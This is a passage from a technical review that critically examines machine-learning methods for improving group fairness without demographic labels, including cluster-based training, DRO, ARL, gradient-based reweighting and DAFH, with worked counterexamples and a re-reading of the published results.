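| Method | AUC gap, recorded groups | AUC gap, clusters | Lowest group AUC, recorded groups | Lowest group AUC, clusters |
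|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 0.0905 | 0.0843 | 0.8340 | 0.8418 |
| FIS | 0.1019 | 0.0967 | 0.8212 | 0.8266 |
| FaMI | 0.0953 | 0.1061 | 0.8113 | 0.8106 |
| FEBS | 0.0940 | 0.0929 | 0.8246 | 0.8369 |
| FairCLIP-OT | 0.1012 | 0.0963 | 0.8083 | 0.8127 |
| FairDi | 0.0824 | 0.0666 | 0.8511 | 0.8686 |

Training on clusters reduced the average gap for five of the six methods, and FairDi improved most. Its overall AUC also rose slightly, from 0.9014 to 0.9050. FaMI, which tries to remove group information from the model's internal features, did worse with clusters. Its gap (0.1061) and lowest AUC (0.8106) were both slightly worse than under ordinary training with no fairness method (0.1053 and 0.8213).

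These are averages over seven ways of dividing patients. Five of them come from HAM10000 (sex, two age splits, and sex combined with each age split), so the same images count five times. Only about 995 of those images are in the test set, so the AUC of the smallest of eight sex-and-age groups may depend on very few malignant cases. The averages come without standard deviations.

The SWAD row is another reason for caution. Masroor and colleagues describe SWAD as a way to make a model generalise better and don't explain how it uses group labels. If it doesn't use them, the gap can change by 0.006 without the clusters.

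### The worst-cluster bound

Masroor and colleagues justify the method with a short proof. Suppose a demographic group $G$ consists of whole clusters, so that every cluster lies either entirely inside $G$ or entirely outside it. The group's average loss is then a weighted average of the losses of its clusters:

$$L(G)=\sum_{C_k\subseteq G}\frac{|C_k|}{|G|}\,R_k\;\le\;\max_k R_k$$

If a group is made up of whole clusters, its loss is the average of their losses, weighted by size, so it cannot exceed the worst cluster's loss. For example, if women made up two clusters of 300 and 100 images with losses of 0.2 and 0.4, their average loss would be 0.25. Lowering the worst cluster's loss therefore lowers the maximum possible loss for every such group. A group's loss also cannot be lower than the best cluster's, so if both sexes were made up of whole clusters, a small gap between clusters would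 guarantee a small gap in loss between men and women.

The bound does not hold for AUC, because AUC is calculated over pairs of people, not averaged over individuals. Suppose one cluster has a benign case scored 0.1 and a malignant one scored 0.3, and another has a benign case scored 0.5 and a malignant one scored 0.9. Each cluster has an AUC of 1, but the AUC across both is 0.75, because the malignant case at 0.3 ranks below the benign case at 0.5.

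The proof also depends entirely on the condition about whole clusters. Suppose instead that $G$ has members in every cluster and that no cluster's average loss exceeds $c$. The total loss is then at most $cN$. In the worst case, all of it falls on members of $G$, so

$$L(G)\;\le\;\frac{c\,N}{|G|}$$

For a group that makes up half of the population, the limit is $2c$. A developer could derive the same limit without clustering, knowing only that the average loss over everyone is at most $c$.

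### Clusters that mix the groups

The clusters in HAM10000 do not meet the condition. The table gives their make-up and the performance of a model with ordinary training. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of malignancy and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The last column is $p(1-p)$, the Brier score from predicting the cluster's malignancy rate $p$ for every image in it.

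| Cluster | Malignant | Women | Over 60 | AUC | Brier score | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 51% | 21% | none | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 19% | 61% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 3% | 54% | 26% | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 27% | 55% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.176 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 36% | 36% | 65% | 0.61 | 0.226 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 14% | 41% | 44% | 0.76 | 0.109 | 0.118 |
| 6 | 66% | 30% | 76% | 0.73 | 0.196 | 0.223 |

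Every cluster contains both sexes and both age groups, so neither women nor the over-60s are a union of whole clusters. The bound therefore cannot explain why the gaps between recorded groups shrank.

Masroor and colleagues also report low scores for average purity, a measure from *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025). For each value of an attribute, such as "female", it finds the value's highest share in any cluster where that value is the most common, then averages these shares over the values. Each share is calculated as $n_{s,a}/(n_s+c)$, where the constant $c$ lowers the scores of small clusters. HAM10000 scored 0.49 for sex and 0.22 for age, CMMD scored 0.35 for age, and Fitzpatrick17K scored 0.10 for skin type.

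A score of 0.5 is not a natural dividing line, although Masroor and colleagues take lower scores as confirmation that the clusters reflect appearance instead of demographics. Without the constant, the purity for sex calculated from the table is 0.65, the average of 70% men in cluster 6 and 61% women in cluster 1. The correction for small clusters must account for much of the difference from the reported 0.49. Scores also tend to be lower for attributes with more values, because the most common value in a cluster may cover less than half of its members. The percentages in the table are easier to interpret, and they show a moderate link with sex and a stronger one with age.

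They are much more strongly linked to the diagnosis. Malignancy rates range from 0% to 66%, and the Brier scores are close to those of a constant guess. Masroor and colleagues interpret the high Brier scores as reduced reliability on severe cases, but differences in malignancy rate alone would produce most of the variation. Clusters 1 and 4 are better evidence of a weakness, because there the model barely improves on a constant guess and its AUC is close to 0.6.

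### What else could explain the gains

Masroor and colleagues suggest that recorded groups become too small when a method combines several attributes. Sex and four age bands give eight groups, and FairDi needs a teacher for each. With about 8,000 training images, the average group has about 1,000, and patients of 80 and over probably have far fewer. This explanation fits their finding that clusters helped most with combined attributes. However, the clusters are also uneven, as the percentages in the table imply that cluster 3 has only 22 test images.

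The link with diagnosis suggests another explanation. A cluster in which most lesions are malignant poses a different problem from one in which almost none are, and training a separate teacher for each may simply produce a better classifier. Any group with many patients in the difficult clusters would then benefit. Better predictions in cluster 6, for example, would mostly help men and people over 60. This would reduce the part of the hidden gap that comes from how groups are distributed across clusters, but not the part that comes from unequal treatment within a cluster.

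One experiment counts against the idea that LHCF works by rediscovering demographic groups. Masroor and colleagues added the recorded attributes to the embeddings before clustering, which should have brought the clusters closer to those groups. The results on HAM10000 got worse on nearly every measure.

Masroor and colleagues do not report repeating the training with random clusters of the same sizes. This control would test whether FairDi's benefit comes from the choice of groups or from training several teachers. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives some reason to expect that random clusters would do worse, since it found that how subgroups are defined can determine whether a method succeeds or fails. It advises practitioners to consider what causes a bias before applying a remedy to whichever group performs badly.

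Whether clusters follow a demographic attribute also depends on the kind of image. Queiroz, Anjos and Berton (2024), in *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography*, clustered the embeddings of 58,662 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection. One cluster was 2.20% female and another 97.86%, although others were evenly mixed. The clusters separated patients much less clearly by age. A close-up of a skin lesion, unlike a chest X-ray, shows little anatomy that differs between the sexes, which may be why the clusters in HAM10000 are so mixed.

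Their clustering algorithm left 14,785 of the X-rays, about a quarter, in no cluster. They used the rest to draw a more balanced sample, which reduced the difference between the shares of men and women from 9.16 percentage points to 4.72. In a second collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, the difference fell from 6.4 points to 0.24. Queiroz and colleagues did not test whether a diagnostic model trained on the more balanced samples would be fairer.

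### Raising the weight of people the model serves badly

A mixed cluster can have a low average loss even when a minority inside it has a high one. Two older methods avoid this problem by not using clusters and instead giving more weight in training to the people for whom the model performs badly.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, were concerned with services such as speech recognition. If a service works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it, the next model trains on less of their data, and its errors for the remaining users get worse. Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the population within a set distance:

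$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{dro}}(\theta)=\sup_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)],\qquad r=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\right)^2$$

$P$ is the actual population, $Q$ is a reweighted one, and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the share of the smallest group the developer wants to protect. With $\alpha_{\min}=0.2$, the radius $r$ is 16. Giving members of a 20% group a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0 produces a population at a distance of 4 from $P$, well inside the radius. The worst reweighting within the radius is at least as bad as this one, so $\mathcal{R}_{\text{dro}}$ is an upper limit on the group's loss. This holds for any group whose share is at least $\alpha_{\min}$, without the condition about whole clusters.

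In practice, the algorithm ignores everyone whose loss is below a threshold $\eta$ and minimises the squared excess over $\eta$ for everyone else. Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on an autocomplete system for tweets. They asked crowd workers to type tweets in either African-American or Standard American English, then simulated how the two user groups would grow or shrink. DRO raised median satisfaction with the African-American tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, but left the other group slightly worse off.

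DRO protects any large enough set of people, so the worst-served set may consist of outliers. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem about worst-group fairness. Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for loans, criminality or admissions, where the minority that DRO implicitly defines may differ from the groups known to suffer from bias.

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), from Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, narrows the choice. A second model, the adversary, sets each person's weight using only the features $x$ and the recorded outcome $y$:

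$$\lambda(x_i,y_i)=1+n\cdot\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)}$$

The adversary adjusts $f$ to maximise the weighted loss, while the main model adjusts its predictions to reduce it. In the experiments, $f$ was close to linear, so it could raise the weight of a broad region of the data but not of scattered outliers.

Lahoti and colleagues tuned the models without any demographic data. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, ARL raised the lowest AUC of any group from 0.867 to 0.881. On law school admissions data it rose from 0.790 to 0.798, while DRO reduced it to 0.683 even with its threshold tuned for overall AUC. On COMPAS it fell from 0.674 to 0.658 under ARL. Lahoti and colleagues suspect noisy labels, and also found that race was hard to predict from the COMPAS data. A linear model could identify it with an accuracy of only 0.61, against 0.90 in Adult. (Accuracy can be high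 just because most people belong to one group, so the comparison is rough.)

*SURE* (Chakrabarti, 2023) restricts the weights further, to boxes such as "income between two values and age between two others". The algorithm divides each feature into intervals and looks for one that contains a larger share of the model's errors than of its correct predictions, by at least two standard errors. It then narrows the box by repeating the search within that interval on another feature, usually using no more than three features in total. Everyone in the box gets more weight, including people whom the model classified correctly. If no interval passes the test, the weights stay the same. The two-standard-error threshold doesn't rise with the number of features, so a search over many features will sometimes find a box by chance.

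### Grouping by gradients

A model's gradients combine information about people's features with information about its errors. A gradient describes how training on one case would change the model. For the last layer of a neural network, it is the case's internal representation $z$ multiplied by the prediction error. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, drop the sign of the error:

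$$g=z\,|\hat{y}-y|$$

Suppose two applicants both have the representation (2, 1) and the model gives each a 90% chance of repaying. If one repays and the other defaults, their gradients are (0.2, 0.1) and (1.8, 0.9). Clustering by $z$ would put these applicants together, but clustering by $g$ might separate them.

The Graph of Gradients (GoG) method links each person to the $K$ people with the most similar gradients, rather than forming clusters with fixed boundaries. An adversary like the one in ARL then sets the weights, but each person's weight also depends on their neighbours' data. A single mislabelled case with ordinary neighbours is therefore less likely to get an extreme weight.

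GoG assumes that gradients reveal more about the sensitive attribute than features do. Luo and colleagues argue that knowing the error as well as the features never reduces the information available, and increases it whenever errors differ by group among people with the same features. This is true when the features and the error are both known, but GoG uses their product, which can lose information. For example, everyone the model classifies correctly with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, regardless of group.

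Their more detailed argument assumes linear relationships with random noise. It compares the attribute's correlation with the product of feature and error to its correlation with the feature alone. The ratio they derive is

$$\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{2a^2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}$$

where $a$ is the slope that links the feature to the attribute, and $\mu_a,\mu_b$ and $\sigma_a,\sigma_b$ are the means and standard deviations of the two noise terms. If both means are zero, as most linear models assume, the ratio is zero and the gradient has no correlation with the attribute at all.

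The experiments used insurance claims from BNP Paribas Cardif, intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, and the COMPAS dataset. The figures are AUC in per cent for COMPAS and BNP, and the accuracy of the model's top 20 predicted diagnoses for MIMIC-III.

| | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, GoG | Worst group, GoG without gradients | Everyone, ordinary training | Everyone, GoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
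| COMPAS | 41.05 | 44.85 | 44.36 | 64.32 | 57.15 |
| BNP | 48.25 | 50.27 | 49.98 | 73.28 | 69.55 |
| MIMIC-III | 19.32 | 20.46 | 20.31 | 24.64 | 23.25 |

GoG did better for the worst group than DRO and ARL on all three datasets, and it reduced differences in equalized odds by about a third. But it lowered overall performance on all three, including by seven points on COMPAS. Even after the improvement, the worst group in COMPAS had an AUC below 50%, worse than random guessing, and the worst group in BNP was barely above 50%. Luo and colleagues used a statistical test to choose four anonymised columns as the "protected" attributes in BNP, so we can't tell which people the method helped there.

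Removing the gradients lowered the worst group's score by half a point or less, about the size of the variation between runs. Most of the benefit in the two larger datasets came from sharing information between neighbours. In the experiments, training stopped when results for the worst group in the validation data no longer improved. A bank without data on sensitive attributes could not apply that rule, because it wouldn't know which group was worst.

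Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, apply the idea to networks of people, such as the users of a social network, without forming groups. They first train a model mainly on the cases it already predicts with confidence, which is meant to exaggerate its bias. For each person $u$ whom this model misclassifies, they measure the size of the gradient with respect to that person's features and rescale it to a number $\tilde{k}_u$ between 0 and 1. They then train a new model, giving those people a weight of $1+\lambda\tilde{k}_u$ and everyone else a weight of 1.

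This helps a disadvantaged group only if its misclassified members have larger gradients than other misclassified people. In seven artificial datasets, the difference in average gradient between two groups correlated at 0.93 with the demographic parity gap. On real data, the groups' gradients hardly overlapped in a German dataset but overlapped completely in one from Pokec, a Slovak social network. Zhu and colleagues also prove that their weights reduce the disparity in loss, but the proof assumes most of what it needs to show, namely that the minority gets larger weights and that the weighted training favours it.

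Unlike LHCF and GoG, Grad2Fair was evaluated on demographic parity. With one common type of network model, the gap between age groups in a credit card dataset fell from 11.9 percentage points to 4.7, and accuracy rose slightly. The standard deviation over five runs was 4.6 points, so the results must have varied widely between runs. In a second Pokec sample, the gap between regions fell from 2.8 points to 0.9. Both results come from a version without the bias-exaggerating stage, which Zhu and colleagues left out after finding that it often made fairness worse. A developer who couldn't measure the gap would have had only accuracy to guide the decision to drop that stage.

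Zhu and colleagues also propose GradDist, which estimates bias from the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of gradients. Its estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with the level of bias built into artificial data. An ordinary model had a parity gap of 8.2 points on the Pokec data with overlapping gradients, but GradDist cannot detect such a gap if the two groups' gradients form a single peak.

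### Why these weights need not produce parity

Methods that raise the weight of badly served people respond to errors, but a model can make unequal decisions even when it makes no errors. In the loan example from the opening section, a perfect model would approve the 60% of men and 50% of women who would repay. Its loss would be zero for both sexes, so DRO and ARL would have nothing to correct, even though the approval rates would differ by ten percentage points. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that their goal permits inequalities.

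Equalising results across groups can also leave the worst-served group worse off. Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with MinDiff, a method that uses recorded sex and race to equalise false positive rates. MinDiff kept the gaps between groups small, but on the Adult dataset its lowest group AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.867 for ordinary training. On the law school data its lowest group AUC was 0.805, slightly higher than ARL's, so reducing gaps does not always conflict with serving the worst-off group well.

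Islam and colleagues, who found that DRO and ARL often failed tests of demographic parity, report the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. ARL widened it from 0.114 to 0.175 in data on credit card defaults and left it almost unchanged in two income datasets. DRO narrowed it from 0.164 to 0.146 on Adult, but the ratio of women's rate to men's also fell, from 0.35 to 0.31. These figures imply that the rate fell from roughly 9% to 7% for women and from 25% to 21% for men, so the gap narrowed because fewer people of either sex got a favourable prediction.

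Their own method, Shared Latent Space-based Debiasing (SLSD), aims at parity directly. It still depends on a proxy, because it uses the estimator described earlier, which they carry over from another dataset. Two encoders convert the datasets into a shared numerical representation. Because the datasets contain different people, the encoders match people across them by outcome, favourable with favourable and unfavourable with unfavourable. The estimator learns to predict sex from this representation, then labels the people in the target dataset. The more confident half of these labels serves as training data for improving the rest. Finally, an adversary learns to predict the estimated sex from the main model's predictions, while the main model learns to prevent this.

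On Adult, SLSD cut the gap from 0.164 to 0.078, but overall AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.828. A variant given the recorded sex of 1% of the training examples cut the gap to 0.103 with an AUC of 0.900. On the credit card data, that variant cut the gap from 0.114 to 0.080 and kept almost all of the AUC, although Islam and colleagues had added an artificial feature to this data that was closely related to both sex and the outcome. The benefit depends on how similar the two datasets are. When Islam and colleagues used Adult to estimate race in COMPAS, SLSD reduced the gap only from 0.235 to 0.221.

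## Learning the groups and their classifiers together

Clusters formed before training may describe the data well but still be useless for prediction. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, propose learning the partition and a classifier for each group at the same time. Their method, DAFH, looks for groups that would each prefer their own classifier to the alternatives, rather than for equal results. This preference-based aim comes from earlier work on groups with a recorded attribute.

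### Separate classifiers for known groups

A pooled classifier can fail when a feature predicts different outcomes in different groups. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in two groups, but in opposite directions. The most accurate pooled linear classifier fits the larger group and misclassifies everyone in the smaller one. Adding group membership as an input doesn't solve this, because a linear classifier still gives the feature the same weight for everybody. Decoupled classifiers, one trained for each group, make no errors in this example.

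In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) asked when such separate treatment is fair. Their "preferred treatment" condition is met when no group would get more positive decisions under another group's classifier. In an artificial dataset, separate classifiers gave positive decisions to 16% of one group and 85% of the other, and were 87% accurate. A classifier with equal rates was only 57% accurate. Classifiers that met the preferred treatment condition were also 87% accurate, but their rates were still very far apart, at 20% and 84%.

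Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, replaced positive decisions with accuracy. Write $R_k(h)$ for the error rate of classifier $h$ in group $k$, $h_k$ for the group's own classifier and $h_0$ for the pooled one. Their two conditions are

$$\text{rationality: } R_k(h_k)\le R_k(h_0),\qquad \text{envy-freeness: } R_k(h_k)\le R_k(h_j)\;\text{ for every other group } j$$

In the opening loan example, the bank approved 40 of 100 women and was right about 70. Suppose the men's classifier would approve 55 of these women and be right about 65. The women would envy the men by the standard of Zafar and colleagues, but not by that of Ustun and colleagues. Patients naturally want an accurate diagnosis, but a loan applicant who would default may prefer to be approved by mistake.

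Meeting both conditions is weak evidence that a partition is good. If each group gets the classifier with the fewest errors on its own training data, both conditions hold on those data by definition, even if people are assigned to groups at random. A useful partition must also produce sizeable gains and meet the conditions for new people.

Ustun and colleagues therefore build a tree. They start with the pooled classifier and repeatedly split a group by one recorded attribute, choosing the split with the lowest estimated risk that some group would prefer another classifier. They then discard trees that fail statistical tests on held-out data. TreeLR uses logistic regression, while TREE01 directly minimises the number of training errors. A simpler baseline, LR-All, fits a separate logistic regression for every combination of the attributes, such as the 12 combinations of gender, immigrant status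 and marital status in Adult.

The tests start from the assumption that a group does at least as well with its own classifier as with another group's. Suppose the two classifiers disagree about ten members of a small group, and the other group's classifier is right about seven of them. The one-sided p-value is 0.17, so this doesn't count as a violation at the 10% level that Ustun and colleagues use.

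### The DAFH algorithm

DAFH replaces the recorded attributes with a group classifier, a small neural network that assigns people to $K$ groups by their features. Each group has its own logistic regression. The aim is to make the gains from having a separate classifier as large as possible:

$$\max\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big\{\big[R_k(h_0)-R_k(h_k)\big]+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[R_k(h_j)-R_k(h_k)\big]\Big\}$$

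The term with $h_0$ is the group's gain over the pooled classifier, and the sum over $j$ covers its gains over the other groups' classifiers.

This is hard to optimise, partly because each error rate has the size of a group in its denominator, and that size changes as people move. Cai and colleagues replace it with $n$, the size of the whole dataset. Let $L_i^k$ be 1 if classifier $k$ is wrong about person $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_i^k$ be 1 if the person belongs to group $k$ and 0 otherwise. Leaving out a constant, the new objective is

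$$\frac{1}{nK^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(L_i^k-2K\,\pi_i^k L_i^k\big)$$

Cai and colleagues derive this surrogate as a lower bound on the original, but the derivation assumes that every group already satisfies rationality and envy-freeness. The surrogate also gives small groups little weight. If a group of 10 people among 1,000 has an error rate 50 percentage points higher under its own classifier than under the pooled one, its gain counts as −0.5 in the original braces but only −0.005 in the surrogate.

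Each person belongs to exactly one group, so the pooled classifier's errors add up to the same total under every partition and are part of the constant. During training, DAFH therefore never checks whether a group would have been better off with the pooled classifier.

Assignments and errors of exactly 0 or 1 give the algorithm no gradient, so DAFH uses smooth versions. For example, an applicant might belong to group 1 with probability 0.6 and to group 2 with probability 0.4. The algorithm goes through the training data, adjusting the group classifier and then each group's logistic regression in the direction that raises the objective. If group 1's logistic regression is wrong about an applicant and group 2's is right, the algorithm adjusts the group classifier to raise that applicant's probability of belonging to group 2. It then adjusts each logistic regression to better fit the applicants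 likely to be assigned to its group.

In early trials, the group classifier tended to put most people in one group, so Cai and colleagues added a penalty $\lambda\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's output and equal probabilities. $\Gamma$ is zero when the output probabilities are equal and grows as they become more uneven. The published formula adds $\lambda\Gamma$ to an objective that the algorithm maximises, which would reward imbalance, so a working version has to subtract it.

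The penalty is strong at the settings used. With two groups and $\lambda=10$, if $\Gamma$ measures group shares, the penalty for a split more uneven than about 72 to 28 exceeds any possible gain in the rest of the objective. If the algorithm instead calculates $\Gamma$ for each person, the penalty discourages confident assignments even when the groups are equal in size.

### How errors by other classifiers raise the objective

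The surrogate multiplies each classifier's error on a person by $1-2K\pi_i^k$. With two groups, an applicant assigned to classifier 1 with probability 60% and to classifier 2 with probability 40% gives multipliers of −1.4 and −0.6, so training pushes both classifiers towards the right answer. At 90% and 10%, the multipliers are −2.6 and +0.6, so training pushes classifier 2 towards the wrong answer. This happens whenever the probability of assignment to a classifier falls below $1/(2K)$, which is 25% for two groups.

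Once the assignments are definite, each person in a two-group partition adds the following to the objective, apart from a common factor:

$$(\text{error by the other classifier})-3\times(\text{error by the assigned classifier})$$

Consider 100 people in two groups.

| | Errors by assigned classifier | Errors by other classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups use the same classifier | 20 | 20 | −40 |
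| The two classifiers always disagree | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| They always disagree and are less accurate | 30 | 70 | −20 |

The objective is 60 higher in the middle row than in the top row, although the number of correct decisions is the same. Envy is lower only because the alternative is worse. The objective is also higher in the bottom row than in the top row, even though ten more people get a wrong decision. If the shared classifier in the top row is the pooled one, at least one group in the bottom row is worse off than under the pooled classifier, which violates rationality. With equal group sizes, the original objective also ranks the bottom row above the top row.

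Two classifiers that always disagree could also be very simple. The group classifier could send everyone it expects to repay to group 1, where the logistic regression approves everybody, and the rest to group 2, where it refuses everybody. The groups would then just be the model's own predictions, and their approval rates would differ by 100 percentage points. Cai and colleagues don't report how often their classifiers disagree or how closely the groups follow the outcome.

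In their results on Arrest, a COMPAS dataset, no group gained more than 10 points of accuracy over the pooled classifier, but one group's own classifier beat the other group's by 30 points. For that group, the other classifier was therefore at least 20 points less accurate than the pooled one. Some of this gap could be ordinary specialisation, because LR-All never trains a classifier to be wrong about other groups, yet its corresponding figures on Adult were 17.6 and 33.3 points.

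### Comparing learned groups with an attribute split in theory

Cai and colleagues also state a theorem about how DAFH compares with a partition by the hidden attribute. Let $\text{obj}^*$ be the highest value of the original objective that classifiers can reach on the attribute groups, and $\text{obj}$ the highest value on the learned groups. The theorem states that

$$\text{obj}^*-\text{obj}\;\le\;3\max_k\,\text{disc}(P_k,P_k^*)$$

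where $P_k$ and $P_k^*$ are the distributions of people in learned group $k$ and attribute group $k$. To find the discrepancy, take two available classifiers and compare how often they disagree in each of these groups. The discrepancy is the largest difference for any pair of classifiers.

A corollary applies when the features determine each person's attribute exactly, through a function that the group classifier can represent. If the discrepancy is also zero, the learned groups do at least as well as the attribute groups. A postcode that is only correlated with race would not meet the condition. Kallus and colleagues needed a similar condition to calculate a hidden gap, and real data rarely meet it.

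However, a small discrepancy is not enough. For example, suppose there are only two available classifiers and eight people applying. There are four types of applicant, with two people of each type who differ in some other feature.

| Type | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | right | wrong |
| b | wrong | right |
| c | wrong | wrong |
| d | right | right |

The attribute puts types a and d in one group and b and c in the other. A learned partition puts one person of each type in each group. The classifiers disagree about half of the people in every group, so the discrepancy is zero. With the attribute groups, classifier 1 works better for one group and classifier 2 for the other, and the objective reaches 0.5. With the learned groups, both classifiers are wrong about half of each group, and the objective is 0. This example meets the theorem's stated conditions but contradicts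 its conclusion.

If the group classifier can produce the attribute split, the best partition it can produce is still at least as good as that split. But training on the surrogate may not find that best partition.

Cai and colleagues' other theorem bounds the difference between the objective's value on a sample and its true value. With two groups, the smaller group needs about 2,500 people to keep that difference within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The proof assumes the classifiers are fixed, so it doesn't apply to classifiers fitted to the same sample.

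In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) compare using a separate classifier for each group with using the best single classifier that ignores the attribute, allowing any type of classifier and unlimited data. They prove that splitting helps most when the groups have similar features but different relationships between features and outcome. It helps little when the groups' features are very different, because the features then reveal the attribute and a single flexible classifier can treat the groups differently without being given it.

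DAFH can't reproduce the benefit of splitting in the cases where splitting helps most. Its group classifier and decoupled classifiers use only the features, so people with identical features always get the same prediction. Suppose some men and women have identical records, but 90% of the men would repay and only 30% of the women would. Approving all of them is wrong for 10% of the men and 70% of the women, and refusing all of them is wrong for 90% of the men and 30% of the women. Separate classifiers for men and women could approve the men and refuse the women, which would be wrong for only 10% of the men and 30% of the women. The proof in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* excludes this case by assuming that the features determine the outcome.

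### Results on five datasets

Cai and colleagues tested DAFH on Adult, German credit records, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls (Bank), and two COMPAS datasets, one for any reoffending (Arrest) and one for violent reoffending (Violent). They compared it with a single logistic regression fitted to all the training data, and with separate logistic regressions for either the groups defined by one sensitive attribute or the clusters found by k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. All partitions in the table have two groups, and the figures are averages over five random train-test splits.

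| | Attribute | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, attribute split | Accuracy, k-means | Accuracy, DAFH | No-harm score, attribute split | No-harm score, DAFH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | race | 81.29% | 80.70% | 82.90% | 83.36% | 91.64% | 90.70% |
| Arrest | race | 63.84% | 62.01% | 64.86% | 65.72% | 78.60% | 87.05% |
| Violent | race | 81.35% | 79.88% | 83.82% | 81.91% | 91.14% | 91.74% |
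| German | sex | 70.72% | 65.92% | 73.16% | 74.24% | 78.88% | 90.64% |
| Bank | age | 88.91% | 88.77% | 88.92% | 90.20% | 93.42% | 97.71% |

The attribute-split figures for Arrest come from a separate comparison, in which DAFH had an accuracy of 64.72% and a no-harm score of 85.72%. The results for two-group DAFH on Violent are also inconsistent, with an accuracy of 81.91% and a score of 91.74% in the comparison with the attribute split, but 83.18% and 96.28% in the comparison with k-means. Cai and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is larger than DAFH's lead over the pooled classifier in the first comparison. K-means is more accurate than DAFH whichever DAFH figure is used.

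DAFH is more accurate than the attribute split on every dataset, by more than eight points on German credit. But the attribute split is a weak baseline, since it is also less accurate than the pooled classifier on all five. The German data contain 700 good credit risks and 300 bad ones, so labelling everyone a good risk would be more accurate than the attribute split, which scores 65.92%. DAFH is more accurate than the pooled classifier by 0.6 to 3.5 points. The largest difference, on German credit, is about nine more people classified correctly in a test set of 250.

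Cai and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest no-harm score for each dataset. They describe only training and test data, with no validation set. If they used test results to choose the settings, the reported scores are too favourable to DAFH.

### The no-harm score

The no-harm score, which Cai and colleagues call the probability of fairness without harm, is the share of people for whom no other classifier would have done better than the assigned one. It therefore counts everyone who gets a correct prediction and everyone about whom all the classifiers are wrong. On Adult, the split by race scores slightly higher than DAFH only because its classifiers were all wrong about more people (10.94% versus 7.34%, found by subtracting accuracy from the score).

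The pooled classifier would score 100% if every group had a copy of it, because nobody could do better by switching. Cai and colleagues leave its score blank.

DAFH's results on Adult show that the score can rise as predictions get worse. When Cai and colleagues increased the number of groups from two to four, the score rose from 90.70% to 93.98%, but accuracy fell from 83.36% to 80.98%, slightly below the pooled classifier's. The share of people whom every classifier misclassified grew from about 7% to 13%.

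### Whether DAFH reduces accuracy gaps

Cai and colleagues also conclude that DAFH can satisfy parity-based criteria without sensitive attributes. Their evidence is the change in the accuracy gap (the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups) when decoupled classifiers replace the pooled one. A negative number means the gap shrank. The TREE01 row comes from Ustun and colleagues because Cai and colleagues leave that method out.

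| Change in accuracy gap (points) | Adult | Arrest | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by one attribute | 0.6 | −0.1 | −9.7 |
| LR-All | 0.4 | 1.0 | −14.0 |
| TreeLR | −0.4 | −2.7 | −9.8 |
| TREE01 | 1.9 | −2.6 | −8.4 |
| DAFH | −2.91 | −7.9 | −10.29 |

TreeLR's gap on Arrest is almost three times DAFH's, but the two numbers measure different things. DAFH's is the gap between the two groups it learned, while TreeLR's is the largest gap among six groups defined by recorded attributes. The accuracy gap between racial groups could therefore have grown while the gap between DAFH's groups shrank.

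Even on these terms, DAFH doesn't always perform best. On Violent, LR-All had no violations of rationality or envy-freeness and reduced the gap by 14 points, compared with 10.29 for DAFH. Cai and colleagues write that other algorithms fail to avoid violations on all three datasets, but TREE01 had none on any of the five datasets that Ustun and colleagues used.

The data were probably different too. Nearly all the baseline figures are identical to those that Ustun and colleagues published in 2019, which suggests that Cai and colleagues copied them instead of rerunning the methods. The 2019 version of Violent had 10,960 rebalanced records, compared with 4,743 in the DAFH experiments. The later table also lists no violations for TreeLR on Adult, where the 2019 table had one, and its figures for the one-attribute split on Violent match the 2019 results for Zafar and colleagues' method instead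 of those for logistic regression.

Cai and colleagues report DAFH's gap figures at the point where test accuracy was highest. Some of these figures may depend on very few people. On Adult, the largest gain over the pooled classifier was 11.11%, and the largest gain over the other group's classifier was 5.56%. These equal 2/18 and 1/18, so the group behind them may have had only 18 people in the test data.

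### Better groups or a more flexible model

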